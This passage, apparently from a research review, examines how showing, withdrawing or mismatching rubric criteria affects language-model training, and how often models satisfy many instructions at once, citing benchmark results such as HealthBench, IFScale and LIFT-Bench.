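Showing the criteria in the prompt and later withdrawing them helped only when the training update also left them out. Each GRPO update uses a ratio, the probability of a token under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. RuscaRL computes both probabilities as if the model had seen only the question, so the update trains the model to produce good answers from the question alone. The HealthBench score was 45.7 when the criteria were kept in both probabilities and 44.8 when they were kept only in the old model's, the theoretically correct adjustment. Both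 scores are below the 52.0 from the reward alone.

### General scoring rules in the prompt

The condition with the full rubric always in the prompt adapts a method called MeRF, which worked much better in its original form. In *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Throughout training, the prompt stated the scoring rules: 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, −2 for an unreadable one, and 1 point added or deducted for format.

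Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 13% of the puzzles before training, 51% after training on the reward alone, and 63% after training with the rules in the prompt (MeRF). The test prompts did not contain the rules, and putting them back improved the MeRF model's result by only about 2%. The model probably depended so little on the rules because they are the same for every puzzle and contain no information about its solution, whereas Zhou and colleagues' criteria are specific to each question and often contain part of the answer.

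Zhang and colleagues also gave the rules to models that had not been trained with them, which is closer to ordinary prompting. The untrained model did no better with the rules in its prompt, while a model trained on the reward alone did about 4% better. The plain prompt already asked for reasoning in a set format, so the rules added little beyond the fact that right answers score more than wrong ones.

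The rules may not even have to be true. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues reversed the scores in the prompt, so that wrong answers were listed as earning points. Training was unstable for a while, but the model ended up outperforming one trained on the reward alone. It also beat a model whose prompt gave the true scores for correctness but left out those for format. They suggest that the model learned to discount the false scores and still benefited from the full description of what counted.

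General criteria can help a model that wasn't trained with them when they have more content. A criterion about good medical advice, for example, gives a model more information than a rule that correct answers earn 2 points. *Health-SCORE* (2026) groups similar items from many question-specific health rubrics and condenses each group into one general criterion. It reports that putting these criteria in the prompt improves answers without further training.

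### Transfer to other kinds of task

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model trained only on health questions improves elsewhere. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results on two writing tests and on two tests of following precise instructions, IFEval and IFBench:

| Test | Before training | Trained on health | Trained on the test's own domain | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
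| WritingBench | 45.2 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 35.7 |
| IFEval | 71.0 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| IFBench | 26.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 | 33.8 |

Health training raised WritingBench scores by 10.6 points, almost as much as training on writing tasks did. It lowered creative writing scores by 2.3 points and IFEval scores by 3.0. One explanation is that the model learned general habits, such as covering more aspects of a request and organising them under headings. A grader with a list of criteria for a report or a legal document would reward these habits. They could easily hurt a short story, and they don't help with instructions that demand an exact form. In the pair of health answers that Zhou and colleagues print, the trained model's answer is clearly longer and has more headings.

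The medical results support this explanation. Scores rose by 33.0 points on HealthBench and 17.3 on another set of open-ended clinical questions, but by only 1.7 and 0.2 on two multiple-choice exams. The model seems to have learned much more about what a good health answer contains than about medicine.

This comparison doesn't include a model trained on health with the reward alone, so the scaffolding may have contributed nothing to the transfer. A hidden rubric can also produce transfer. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The grader used source material that the model never saw, and the model improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

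### Criteria that the model keeps failing

RuscaRL picks criteria from the rubric at random, so much of its help may go to things the model already does. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, an early alternative, gives the model the criteria that its best answer failed during training, and the model writes one revised answer for the group. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) looks for criteria that the model fails repeatedly.

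The model first writes eight answers without help. Each criterion gets a priority, which is its weight multiplied by the number of answers that failed it. A criterion worth 9 points that two answers failed has priority 18, while one worth 4 points that seven answers failed has priority 28 and goes first. At most five criteria go into the prompt, after a phrase such as "please pay attention to the following aspects". The model writes eight more answers using this prompt, and the grader scores them on the full rubric. An answer counts only if it scores higher than the average unaided answer, since a model can meet the criteria in the prompt and do worse on the rest.

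Training then teaches the model to write the surviving answers from the question alone. It gives more weight to tokens that the model would have been unlikely to choose unaided. A token with probability p gets the weight 0.1/(p + 0.1), which is 0.91 for p = 0.01 and 0.10 for p = 0.9. Ordinary GRPO separately trains the model on its unaided answers. The help stops when it no longer raises the reward much, which is after 60 to 80 steps in the settings for which Hou and colleagues give a figure.

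In one example, a rubric required a disclaimer about medical advice and a recommendation to see an obstetrician before travelling. All eight answers failed it at the start of training. After 300 steps, none failed with RISE-RL, while five of eight still failed with the reward alone.

The choice of criteria seems to matter. On two science tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1 with this selection, 60.5 with the five most heavily weighted criteria and 59.5 with five random ones. Training on the reward alone gave 61.1, so badly chosen criteria may be worse than none. Most of these differences come from one 198-question test, where repeated runs of the same model vary by a few points. In a separate trial on writing, showing five failed criteria worked better than showing one, ten or all of them.

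Hou and colleagues also tested help that continued throughout training, with no criteria in the test prompts. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.4 on HealthBench when the help stopped at step 60, 57.9 with the reward alone and 56.0 when the help never stopped. Compared with the reward alone, permanent help lowered the score by about 2 points, against 15 in Zhou and colleagues' test. The models and data differ, but a smaller loss makes sense because RISE-RL always includes practice without criteria as well.

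### Two attempts to reproduce RuscaRL's advantage

Hou and colleagues ran RuscaRL on their own data, and it did much worse than the reward alone:

| Model and test | Before training | Reward only | RuscaRL | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 37.4 | 52.0 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of eight tests | 47.2 | 56.2 | 48.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, HealthBench | 43.9 | 57.9 | 50.9 | 59.4 |
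| Qwen3-14B, average of eight tests | 57.1 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 70.5 |

In the two training runs they plot, the reward collapsed at about step 100 of 500, exactly when the schedule removed the criteria, and recovered only partly. The comparison is confounded because the RuscaRL runs used Zhou and colleagues' settings, including a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the reward-only runs had no such penalty. The schedule may also need retuning for each model and dataset; Zhou and colleagues retuned it for several of theirs.

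*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-matched comparison. Each reinforcement-learning method trained Qwen3-4B from the same starting point, on the same science questions and with the same number of sampled answers. RuscaRL scored about the same as training with the reward alone on one test (69.3 against 69.4) and 1.9 to 3.3 points lower on the other three, though these runs lasted only 100 updates. Huang and colleagues' own method, which gives help while the model is measurably weak at some skill and withdraws it when the weakness disappears, scored 71.9 on the first test.

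Each of the three teams found its own method worked best. This is common in the field and a reason to discount the margins. They agree that using the rubric as a reward improves the model a good deal. The extra benefit from briefly showing the criteria is smaller and depends on how the criteria are chosen and removed. RISE-RL's average lead over training with the reward alone was 1.3 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. In a writing test where the reward-only run trained for about as long, the lead was 1.2 points.

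### Consequences for ordinary prompts

The 36.8 isn't evidence against putting rubrics in prompts, because the loss came from removing a rubric that the model had relied on, and someone who writes a rubric into a prompt normally leaves it there. The 56.4 doesn't support rubrics in prompts either, since that model apparently answered without one.

In Hou and colleagues' plots of two RuscaRL runs, average rewards were fairly high while the criteria were in the prompts, and they were still below that initial level at the end of training, after the criteria had been withdrawn. Showing the criteria therefore raised the rubric score more than the 500 steps of training did once the criteria were gone. However, the grader used the same criteria that the prompts contained, so the plots mostly show that these models follow instructions. The criteria were also specific to each question, and a user who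 could write them would already know much of what the answer should contain.

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Developers of leading models may already use rubrics as rewards, which would be another reason for common criteria to add little to a prompt.

RISE-RL's way of choosing criteria might also be useful in prompting. A user could run a request several times without a rubric, note which important requirements the answers keep missing, and add only those to the prompt. Hou and colleagues tested this selection only as part of training, but it would at least keep out requirements that the model already meets.

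## What happens when the rubric is generic, noisy or meant for another question

*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated its rubric-based training with deliberately bad rubrics, and most of the improvement remained. This is the most direct test of whether criteria help by telling a model what a particular answer needs. If they do, a rubric for the wrong question should do little good. The training method differed from RuscaRL, which briefly put criteria in the writer's prompt, because the writer in this study never received a rubric.

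### A rubric that only the teacher receives

Gu and colleagues call their method Rubric-Conditioned Self-Distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is a rubric in its prompt. The student answers from the question alone. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. It goes through the student's answer and, at each point, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

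loss = average over the student's answers of Σₜ Σᵥ T(v) × log[T(v) / S(v)],

where t runs over the positions in the answer and v over the possible next tokens. T(v) is the teacher's probability, p(v | question, rubric, answer so far), and S(v) is the student's, p(v | question, answer so far). The inner sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two agree. It becomes large when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher favours.

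One of the test problems asks for the pressure of ten moles of ethane at 27 °C. When the student is about to write the temperature, it might give a probability of 0.6 to the correct value in kelvin and 0.4 to "27". A criterion about converting units might move the teacher to 0.9 and 0.1. This position adds 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 to the loss, and training raises the student's probability for the kelvin value. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on a rubric score gives one number for the whole answer.

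The rubrics came from an earlier stage of training, in which a model learned to write them from the question alone. Its teacher also had a reference answer.

Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. Three have known answers: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), SciBench (college science problems) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense). On the other three, RaR-Science, ResearchQA and RubricHub, a model grades open-ended answers. The model's average score was 65.9 before training and 69.6 after reinforcement learning on rubric scores. Distillation reached 69.7 with a reference answer in the teacher's prompt and 70.6 with the learned rubrics.

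### Four kinds of bad rubric

Gu and colleagues then degraded the rubrics in four ways. The table averages their scores by type of test:

| Rubric in the teacher's prompt | GPQA-Diamond | Three tests with known answers | Three graded tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 73.3 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| One generic rubric for all questions | 62.1 | 74.2 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
| Half the items swapped for another question's | 61.6 | 74.3 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
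| A rubric from another question | 63.3 | 74.7 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Half the items removed | 63.0 | 74.7 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| The full learned rubric | 64.5 | 75.4 | 65.8 | 70.6 |

The right rubric raised the average by 4.7 points and the mismatched one raised it by 4.1, so about 87% of the gain didn't depend on having the right rubric. The mismatched rubric also did slightly better than the correct reference answer (70.0 against 69.7).

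The rubric's relevance seems to matter more on the tests with known answers. On those tests, the mismatched rubric kept about two-thirds of the gain (1.4 of 2.1 points), compared with about nine-tenths on the graded tests (6.7 of 7.3). On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 63.3 with the mismatched rubric and 64.5 with the right one. The reason may be that any rubric leads the model to write the thorough answers that graders like, while only a relevant one helps it reach the correct result.

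However, these differences are small, and Gu and colleagues report no error bars. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.2 points is a little over two questions, and chance could easily produce that even with four answers to each. The order of the results also looks noisy, since a rubric with half its items right did worse on GPQA-Diamond than one with none right (61.6 against 63.3). The graded tests used one answer to each of 500 questions. For a similar experiment, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) reports a standard error of up to 2 points on 500 health questions. All the variants answered the same questions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than this suggests. The gain of four points over the untrained model is probably real, but the gap between the right rubric and the wrong one may be due to chance.

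### How wrong the wrong rubrics were

All the rubrics were for science questions, so another question's rubric often partly applied. Gu and colleagues print a learned rubric for a problem about neutralising soda lime with acid. Its items on calcium oxide are useless for the ethane problem, but those on accurate calculation, correct units and a clear sequence of steps still apply. A rubric for an unrelated task, such as writing a poem, would be a much harder test.

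The learned rubrics were also rather vague. The benchmark's own rubric for the soda-lime problem gives the correct volume of acid, 133.04 cm³. The learned one only requires the response to determine the volume accurately, so swapping it for another question's rubric loses less information than one might expect. Training with the benchmarks' reference rubrics did better by only 0.2 to 0.7 points on the three tests with known answers. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics for the right questions, the average was 69.9, no higher than with the mismatched rubrics.

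Models may also be less sensitive to the details of criteria than people assume. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for health answers and left the answers unchanged. The grader reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) added patterns associated with particular rubrics to the internal activity of models grading essays. The pattern for the right rubric moved scores by only 0.0074 points more than one for a wrong rubric, a difference of under 2% of the right pattern's total effect. These experiments concern graders, but a distillation teacher does a similar job when it assesses text it didn't write against a rubric.

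### Three readings of the result

The criteria may work mainly by telling the model to be careful. The generic rubric comes closest to testing this, since it was the same for every question and still produced 4.0 of the 4.7 points. But a generic rubric for science answers also makes some specific requests, such as showing the reasoning, so this result doesn't prove that a bare "do this carefully" would work as well.

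The training procedure may also produce most of the gain, whatever the rubric contains. Reinforcement learning with a reference answer averaged 69.2, so very different training signals ended up within about 1.5 points of each other. Gu and colleagues would have needed a teacher with no rubric, or with neutral filler of the same length, to measure what the rubric adds. If the teacher and student have the same prompt and settings, their probabilities start out identical and the loss is zero. The added text therefore has to change the teacher's probabilities, but it doesn't have to add information about the question.

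Gu and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the teacher can compensate for bad rubric items "likely by using the reference answer to reconcile rubric errors". This doesn't fit their description of the method. In their equations, the teacher that trains the answering model receives only the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far. The reference answer is used only in the earlier stage, to help train the rubric writer. A rubric borrowed from another question could at most contain traces of that other question's answer.

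The scores alone can't rule this explanation out. If the teacher also had the reference answer, the bad rubrics should give about the same result as the reference answer alone, and they do (69.9 to 70.2 against 69.7). In that case, we would learn little about bad rubrics from the experiment, because the teacher would have had good information in every condition. Gu and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to check whether the teacher had the reference answer. If the equations are right, a simpler explanation is that the teacher sees the question and can ignore rubric items that don't apply to it.

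### Wrong solutions in mathematics training

Researchers who train models on mathematics have run more of the missing controls, with worked solutions in place of rubrics. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a solution to a different problem and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 28.5% to 55.8%, compared with 45.0% when the teacher had the right solution. They tried more kinds of context with the smaller Qwen3-4B:

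| Added to the teacher's prompt | 2024 contest | 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| The right solution | 30.8% | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% | 31.9% |
| The same solution with an error and a wrong answer | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| The right final answer, without a solution | 18.7% | 17.9% |
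| The solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% |

This agrees with Gu and colleagues' main finding, since the right solution was unnecessary and a wrong one worked at least as well. But it also suggests that the procedure doesn't work with just any text, because physics solutions, a trivial sum and an empty prompt all left the model worse than before training. The teacher apparently needed an example of substantial mathematical reasoning, though not one about the same problem. If rubrics work the same way, criteria for another science question would help and criteria for a love poem would do harm. Ichihara and colleagues trained each version only once, so the ranking of the better contexts is uncertain.

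A student model can improve even when nothing is added to its teacher's prompt. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) turned on long-reasoning mode for the teacher but trained the student with it off, so the two differed even without extra text. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.5) with nothing added to the teacher's prompt, 1.7 with another problem's answer, and 3.1 with a polished solution to the right problem. The gain was 1.3 points larger (0.2 to 2.4) with the polished solution than with no added text, but this difference was not significant after correction for six such comparisons. In that setup, more than half of the 3.1-point gain came from the training procedure, and relevant content probably added a little more.

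He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, go further and argue that the solution's content doesn't matter. They trained students to move away from the teacher. In the strongest version, the target for each token is proportional to S²/T, where S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, so a word like "wait" becomes more likely if the teacher, with a solution in its prompt, assigns it a lower probability than the student does. Qwen3-8B rose from 26.5% to 73.8% on the 2024 contest with the right solutions in the teacher's prompt, and to 71.5% with solutions to other problems. Its answers also became nearly four times as long. He and colleagues conclude that the teacher affects how long the student reasons and does not pass on knowledge.

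That may be true of their method, but it doesn't explain Gu and colleagues' result well. Gu and colleagues trained the student toward the teacher, which made students worse in He and colleagues' tests. They also saw no clear trend in answer length, and on the ethane problem the trained model used 2,896 tokens while the untrained one used 9,294. Longer answers aren't always better. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiment, the trivial sum led to answers about three times as long as the other examples did, and most of those longer answers were wrong.

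### A case where the procedure was not enough

Bablani and colleagues, at Apple, tested almost the same method as Gu and colleagues on HealthBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used for RuscaRL. The table gives the best result for each kind of information in the teacher's prompt:

| HealthBench score | Before training | Reference answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
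| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 13.4 | 21.3 |

The rubrics clearly helped and the reference answers didn't, with standard errors of at most 0.8 points. The training procedure was the same, so the text in the teacher's prompt accounts for nearly all of the difference in results here. One likely reason is that a reference answer is a single good response, which the student's answer may not resemble, while criteria apply to many different answers. On the untrained 7B model, a rubric shifted the teacher's probabilities 1.7 times as much as a reference answer did, measured by KL divergence on the student's answers.

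Bablani and colleagues did not test mismatched rubrics, so the advantage could come from the general form of a rubric. I am cautious about assuming this, though, because HealthBench grades answers on the same kind of specific criteria that the teacher received.

They warn that rubrics that don't match the final evaluation may teach the student things that earn no credit. A wrong rubric would therefore probably hurt performance more on HealthBench than it did on the science tests. Measuring how differently the teacher responds to right and wrong rubrics would give some indication of this before any training.

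### Wrong criteria in an ordinary prompt

All of these experiments test training, and a wrong rubric could easily do more damage in a writer's prompt. A teacher assesses an answer that is already on topic, so a wrong rubric can only shift the probabilities of that answer's tokens. A writer starts without an answer and may simply follow the rubric. If it is asked about mild ear pain and given criteria about travel in pregnancy, it might discuss flights.

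Researchers have used this effect to produce poor answers on purpose. According to Skalnes and colleagues, Dhole and Agichtein wanted to know whether rubrics could distinguish good medical answers from bad ones. To get low-quality answers to compare with physicians' answers, they told Qwen3-30B-A3B to satisfy an expert rubric for a different, randomly chosen question. This is the closest match in ordinary prompting to Gu and colleagues' mismatched condition, but the comparison doesn't include the same model's answers without a rubric, so it can't show how much harm the wrong criteria did. The student-essay rubric in Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues' feedback experiment was a milder mismatch and made little difference.

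There is also good evidence that asking a model to take care can improve its output even when the prompt states no criteria. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. Half the prompts also stressed that the competition was important and that the model had to perform well. Judges preferred the output from those prompts in 76.8% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.8 to 81.8%). The effect was weakest for translation, at 61.8%, perhaps because extra effort can't improve a translation as much.

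Other results suggest that the content of criteria does matter in prompts. *RuACT* (2026) looked at criteria for medical questions that none of eight answers from Qwen3-4B had met. With rubric guidance in the prompt, the model met most of them. Without it, sampling 64 answers produced a success for only 21% of them. A general instruction to be careful seems unlikely to close a gap that large, though the researchers measured whether answers met the stated criteria, and meeting them doesn't necessarily make an answer better overall. In *GUIDE* (2025), models judged research ideas using the same background material and a prompt that stressed one criterion, such as significance, novelty or soundness. Stressing significance improved their judgments most, so the choice of criterion mattered, at least for evaluation.

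A direct test would give a model the same request in five versions: alone, with a call for careful work, with a generic rubric, with another question's rubric, and with the right rubric. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a similar control for models that repair their own code. Its placebo prompts keep the layout of the real ones but remove the details of the error or replace them with details from another task. For rubrics, the experimenter should also vary the instruction, because a model told to "satisfy these criteria" may follow irrelevant items, while one told to "use whichever apply" can skip them.

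If the generic rubric did as well as the right one, users could write a single rubric and reuse it. Many developers already do something like this when they put fixed criteria in an assistant's standing instructions. Those criteria will be generic for some requests and wrong for others, so telling the model it may ignore items that don't apply seems a sensible precaution until someone runs the test.

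## How many criteria a model can meet at once

A rubric that developers reuse for every request is likely to grow, since they have reason to add an item whenever they see a new kind of mistake. A longer list covers more of what they want, but it also gives the model more chances to miss an item.

### Why full success becomes rarer

Suppose a writer meets each of k criteria with probability p, and meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of meeting all of them is then p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k:

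| Success on each criterion | All of 10 | All of 27 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

A writer that meets each criterion 95% of the time would meet every item on a 27-item list, the length of Rajasekaran's contract for the level editor, only a quarter of the time. To meet them all nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of 99.6% on each item. An equally weighted rubric score doesn't show this decline, because it averages 0.95 however long the list is. With 50 criteria, for example, the writer misses 2.5 on average. The decline therefore matters most when a single failure spoils the work.

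Criteria may not be independent, mainly because they overlap or conflict. Overlapping criteria tend to pass or fail together, which raises the chance of meeting them all. If a model meets each of 10 criteria 95% of the time, it meets all 10 about 60% of the time when they are independent, but 95% of the time when they are rewordings of one criterion. Conflicting criteria lower the chance of meeting them all. A writer might cover every relevant risk half the time and stay under 100 words half the time, but almost never do both. Conflicts also become more likely as a list grows, because k criteria form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 criteria and 351 for 27. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of being incompatible, a list of 10 would be free of conflicts 64% of the time and a list of 27 only 3%.

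The value of p may also fall as the list grows, even without any conflict.

### Early tests of the power law

The 2024 study *Curse of Instructions* tested this power law on real models. In a Japanese conference paper with detailed figures, the same team (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a model follows several instructions at once from its success rate on each one. They used instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or writing a set number of paragraphs. Given three instructions at once, GPT-4o followed all of them in 61.9% of cases. Multiplying its success rates for each instruction given alone predicted 65.2%. Multiplying the rates measured with all three present predicted 60.9%, so each instruction was slightly harder to follow alongside the others. On programming problems with six style rules, multiplying the rates for each rule given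 alone predicted 68.4%, and the actual rate was 66.0%.

The team thinks the formula worked partly because they had removed contradictory instructions. They also point out that a model rarely has to consider all the instructions at once. A licence notice goes at the top of a program, and a limit on the length of variable names matters only when the model names a variable. A criterion such as "keeps a consistent tone" applies to every sentence, so the formula may fit real rubrics less well.

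A lenient grader can hide much of the decline. In a later paper, *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compared grading by a program with grading by GPT-4o. With ten instructions, 21.3% of answers followed them all according to the program, compared with 65.7% according to GPT-4o.

### Five hundred keywords in one report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced IFScale, the best-known test of long lists, in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (July 2025). They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, such as "accountability". Each word was a separate instruction in a list, and a program checked whether it appeared in exactly that form. They ran each list length five times and retried when a model refused or produced an incoherent report.

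| Share of keywords included | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns. The first two models, which reason before answering, were nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then declined steeply. GPT-4.1 declined at a roughly steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fell quickly and then levelled off. Even a model with a strong average would rarely write a perfect report. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 98.4% of keywords when given 100, but if misses were independent, only about a fifth of its reports would include them all.

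*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-analyses the same reports by counting the total number of keywords included. GPT-4o included about 41 keywords from a list of 50 and 49 from a list of 100. Doubling the list therefore added about eight keywords overall, but the model would include about 17 fewer from any given 50. If those 50 were the important ones, the longer list would be much worse.

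A keyword's position in the list had a moderate effect on how often models missed it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. This ratio generally peaked at 150 to 200 keywords, where models missed late items more often. Beyond 300 keywords, most ratios fell to between 1.0 and 1.5. GPT-4.1 mini's ratio was 3.4 at 100 keywords and 1.6 at 500. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 0.28 at 100 keywords, meaning it missed early items more often, but it made so few errors there that this could easily be chance.

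Models erred by leaving a keyword out or by using a variant of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Omissions made up more of the errors as the lists grew. GPT-4.1 made equal numbers of both errors at 50 keywords, but over five omissions per variant at 500. Llama 4 Scout made 35 omissions per variant at 500. According to a model grader, most reports stayed coherent, though those by o3 and o4-mini got clearly worse. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

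### Results for models of 2026

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test with newer models. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, but it describes its runs in detail and reproduced the original results for three older models. The newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at that length. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest, missing nearly half at 2,000.

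The longest lists also led to different kinds of failure. Gemini often spent its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped to explain that the request was impractical. Claude's safety filter blocked some prompts because of chance combinations of words.

Other tests of 2026 models show much worse results, partly because they count only complete success. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords would fail such a test because it misses 50. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Most rules required or banned a word, and five covered other features, such as length and the opening word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If its success rate per rule had stayed the same, it would have followed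 every rule in 77% of essays with 40 rules. But the implied rate per rule fell from 99.4% with 10 rules to 96.5% with 40, even though the longer lists contained a larger share of simple word rules. Fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is probably part of the difficulty.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested harder rules, such as avoiding a letter or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5 was more likely than not to follow every rule when given up to six, and Claude Opus 4.7 when given up to five. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below even odds at three rules or fewer. Some failures reflect limits on output length, since raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit moved its threshold from three rules to five.

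Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. The average correlation between two rules was 0.07, and the highest correlations were between rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, texts with the wrong number of sentences also tended to fail as acrostics, in which each sentence starts with a prescribed letter. However, the formula doesn't work on the averages for all 15 models. With eight rules, the models followed each rule about 41% of the time, so the formula predicts full success in under 0.1% of cases. The actual figure was 5.7%, probably mostly because of strong models and easy combinations. A user should therefore estimate p for their own model and criteria.

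### Criteria closer to those of a real rubric

A keyword takes up one word, a program can check it, and it rarely affects the rest of the text. A criterion like "explains why the cheaper option is riskier" requires relevant knowledge and several sentences that fit the argument, and a grader has to judge whether the explanation is adequate. Being able to include 5,000 required words is therefore weak evidence of how many such criteria a model can meet. Vasileva found large differences even among mechanical rules. Going from one rule to many barely affected compliance with bans on a word, while compliance fell twice as fast for rules on structure or order as for rules on vocabulary.

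The closest recent test is LIFT-Bench, by Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*. Models write a document on a given topic, with up to 80 criteria. Some are mechanical, and others state what the text should discuss, such as the origins of a sports tournament. A model grades the second kind, and agrees only moderately well with people (an F1 of 0.73). The table gives average scores, which mostly reflect the share of criteria met:

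| | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short document, fewest criteria per section | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Short document, most criteria per section | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| No outline, criteria for the whole text | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

In the first two rows, each criterion applies to one section of an outline. Strong models lost only 4 to 11 points as the number of criteria grew, and the content criteria were among the easiest for them. The small model lost 24 points, and extra content criteria hurt it more than extra mechanical ones. Even at a success rate of 0.93 per criterion, a document with 40 independent criteria would meet all of them only about 5% of the time.

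The strong models scored much lower when the criteria applied to the whole text, although there were only about a tenth as many criteria. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that this setting is the hardest. Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano did as well in this setting as GPT-5.5. Some criteria may make little sense for a whole document.

Two older results allow a rough estimate of how often models meet expert-written criteria. Kutomanov (2026) reports in *Instruction Capacity* that GPT-5 passed every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues in AdvancedIF, a benchmark whose rubrics average 6 to 10 items. If a rubric had eight independent items, that would mean a 97% pass rate on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.7% after one revision with Lee and colleagues' checklists, which averaged ten items, and this also implies about 97% per item. At that rate, a model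 would meet every criterion in a 27-item rubric 44% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but the true figure depends heavily on how hard the criteria are.

### Consequences for the author of a rubric

The advice to leave out criteria the model meets anyway is sensible but has only indirect support. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that seven models met "clear purpose" and "avoid contradictions" at least 99% of the time, but "avoid unsubstantiated superlatives" only 66% to 79%. The first two would take up space in a rubric without separating good drafts from bad ones. However, the models had been given these instructions, so the figures don't show how often they would do the same things without being told. When Yang, Shi and colleagues left requirements out, models reliably met only about two-fifths of them. An author should therefore run the request without a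 criterion before deciding to drop it.

The benefit of dropping a criterion also depends on the model. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of criteria for one section fixed while adding more to other sections. Each increase lowered the first section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. A few unnecessary criteria probably do little harm with a strong model.

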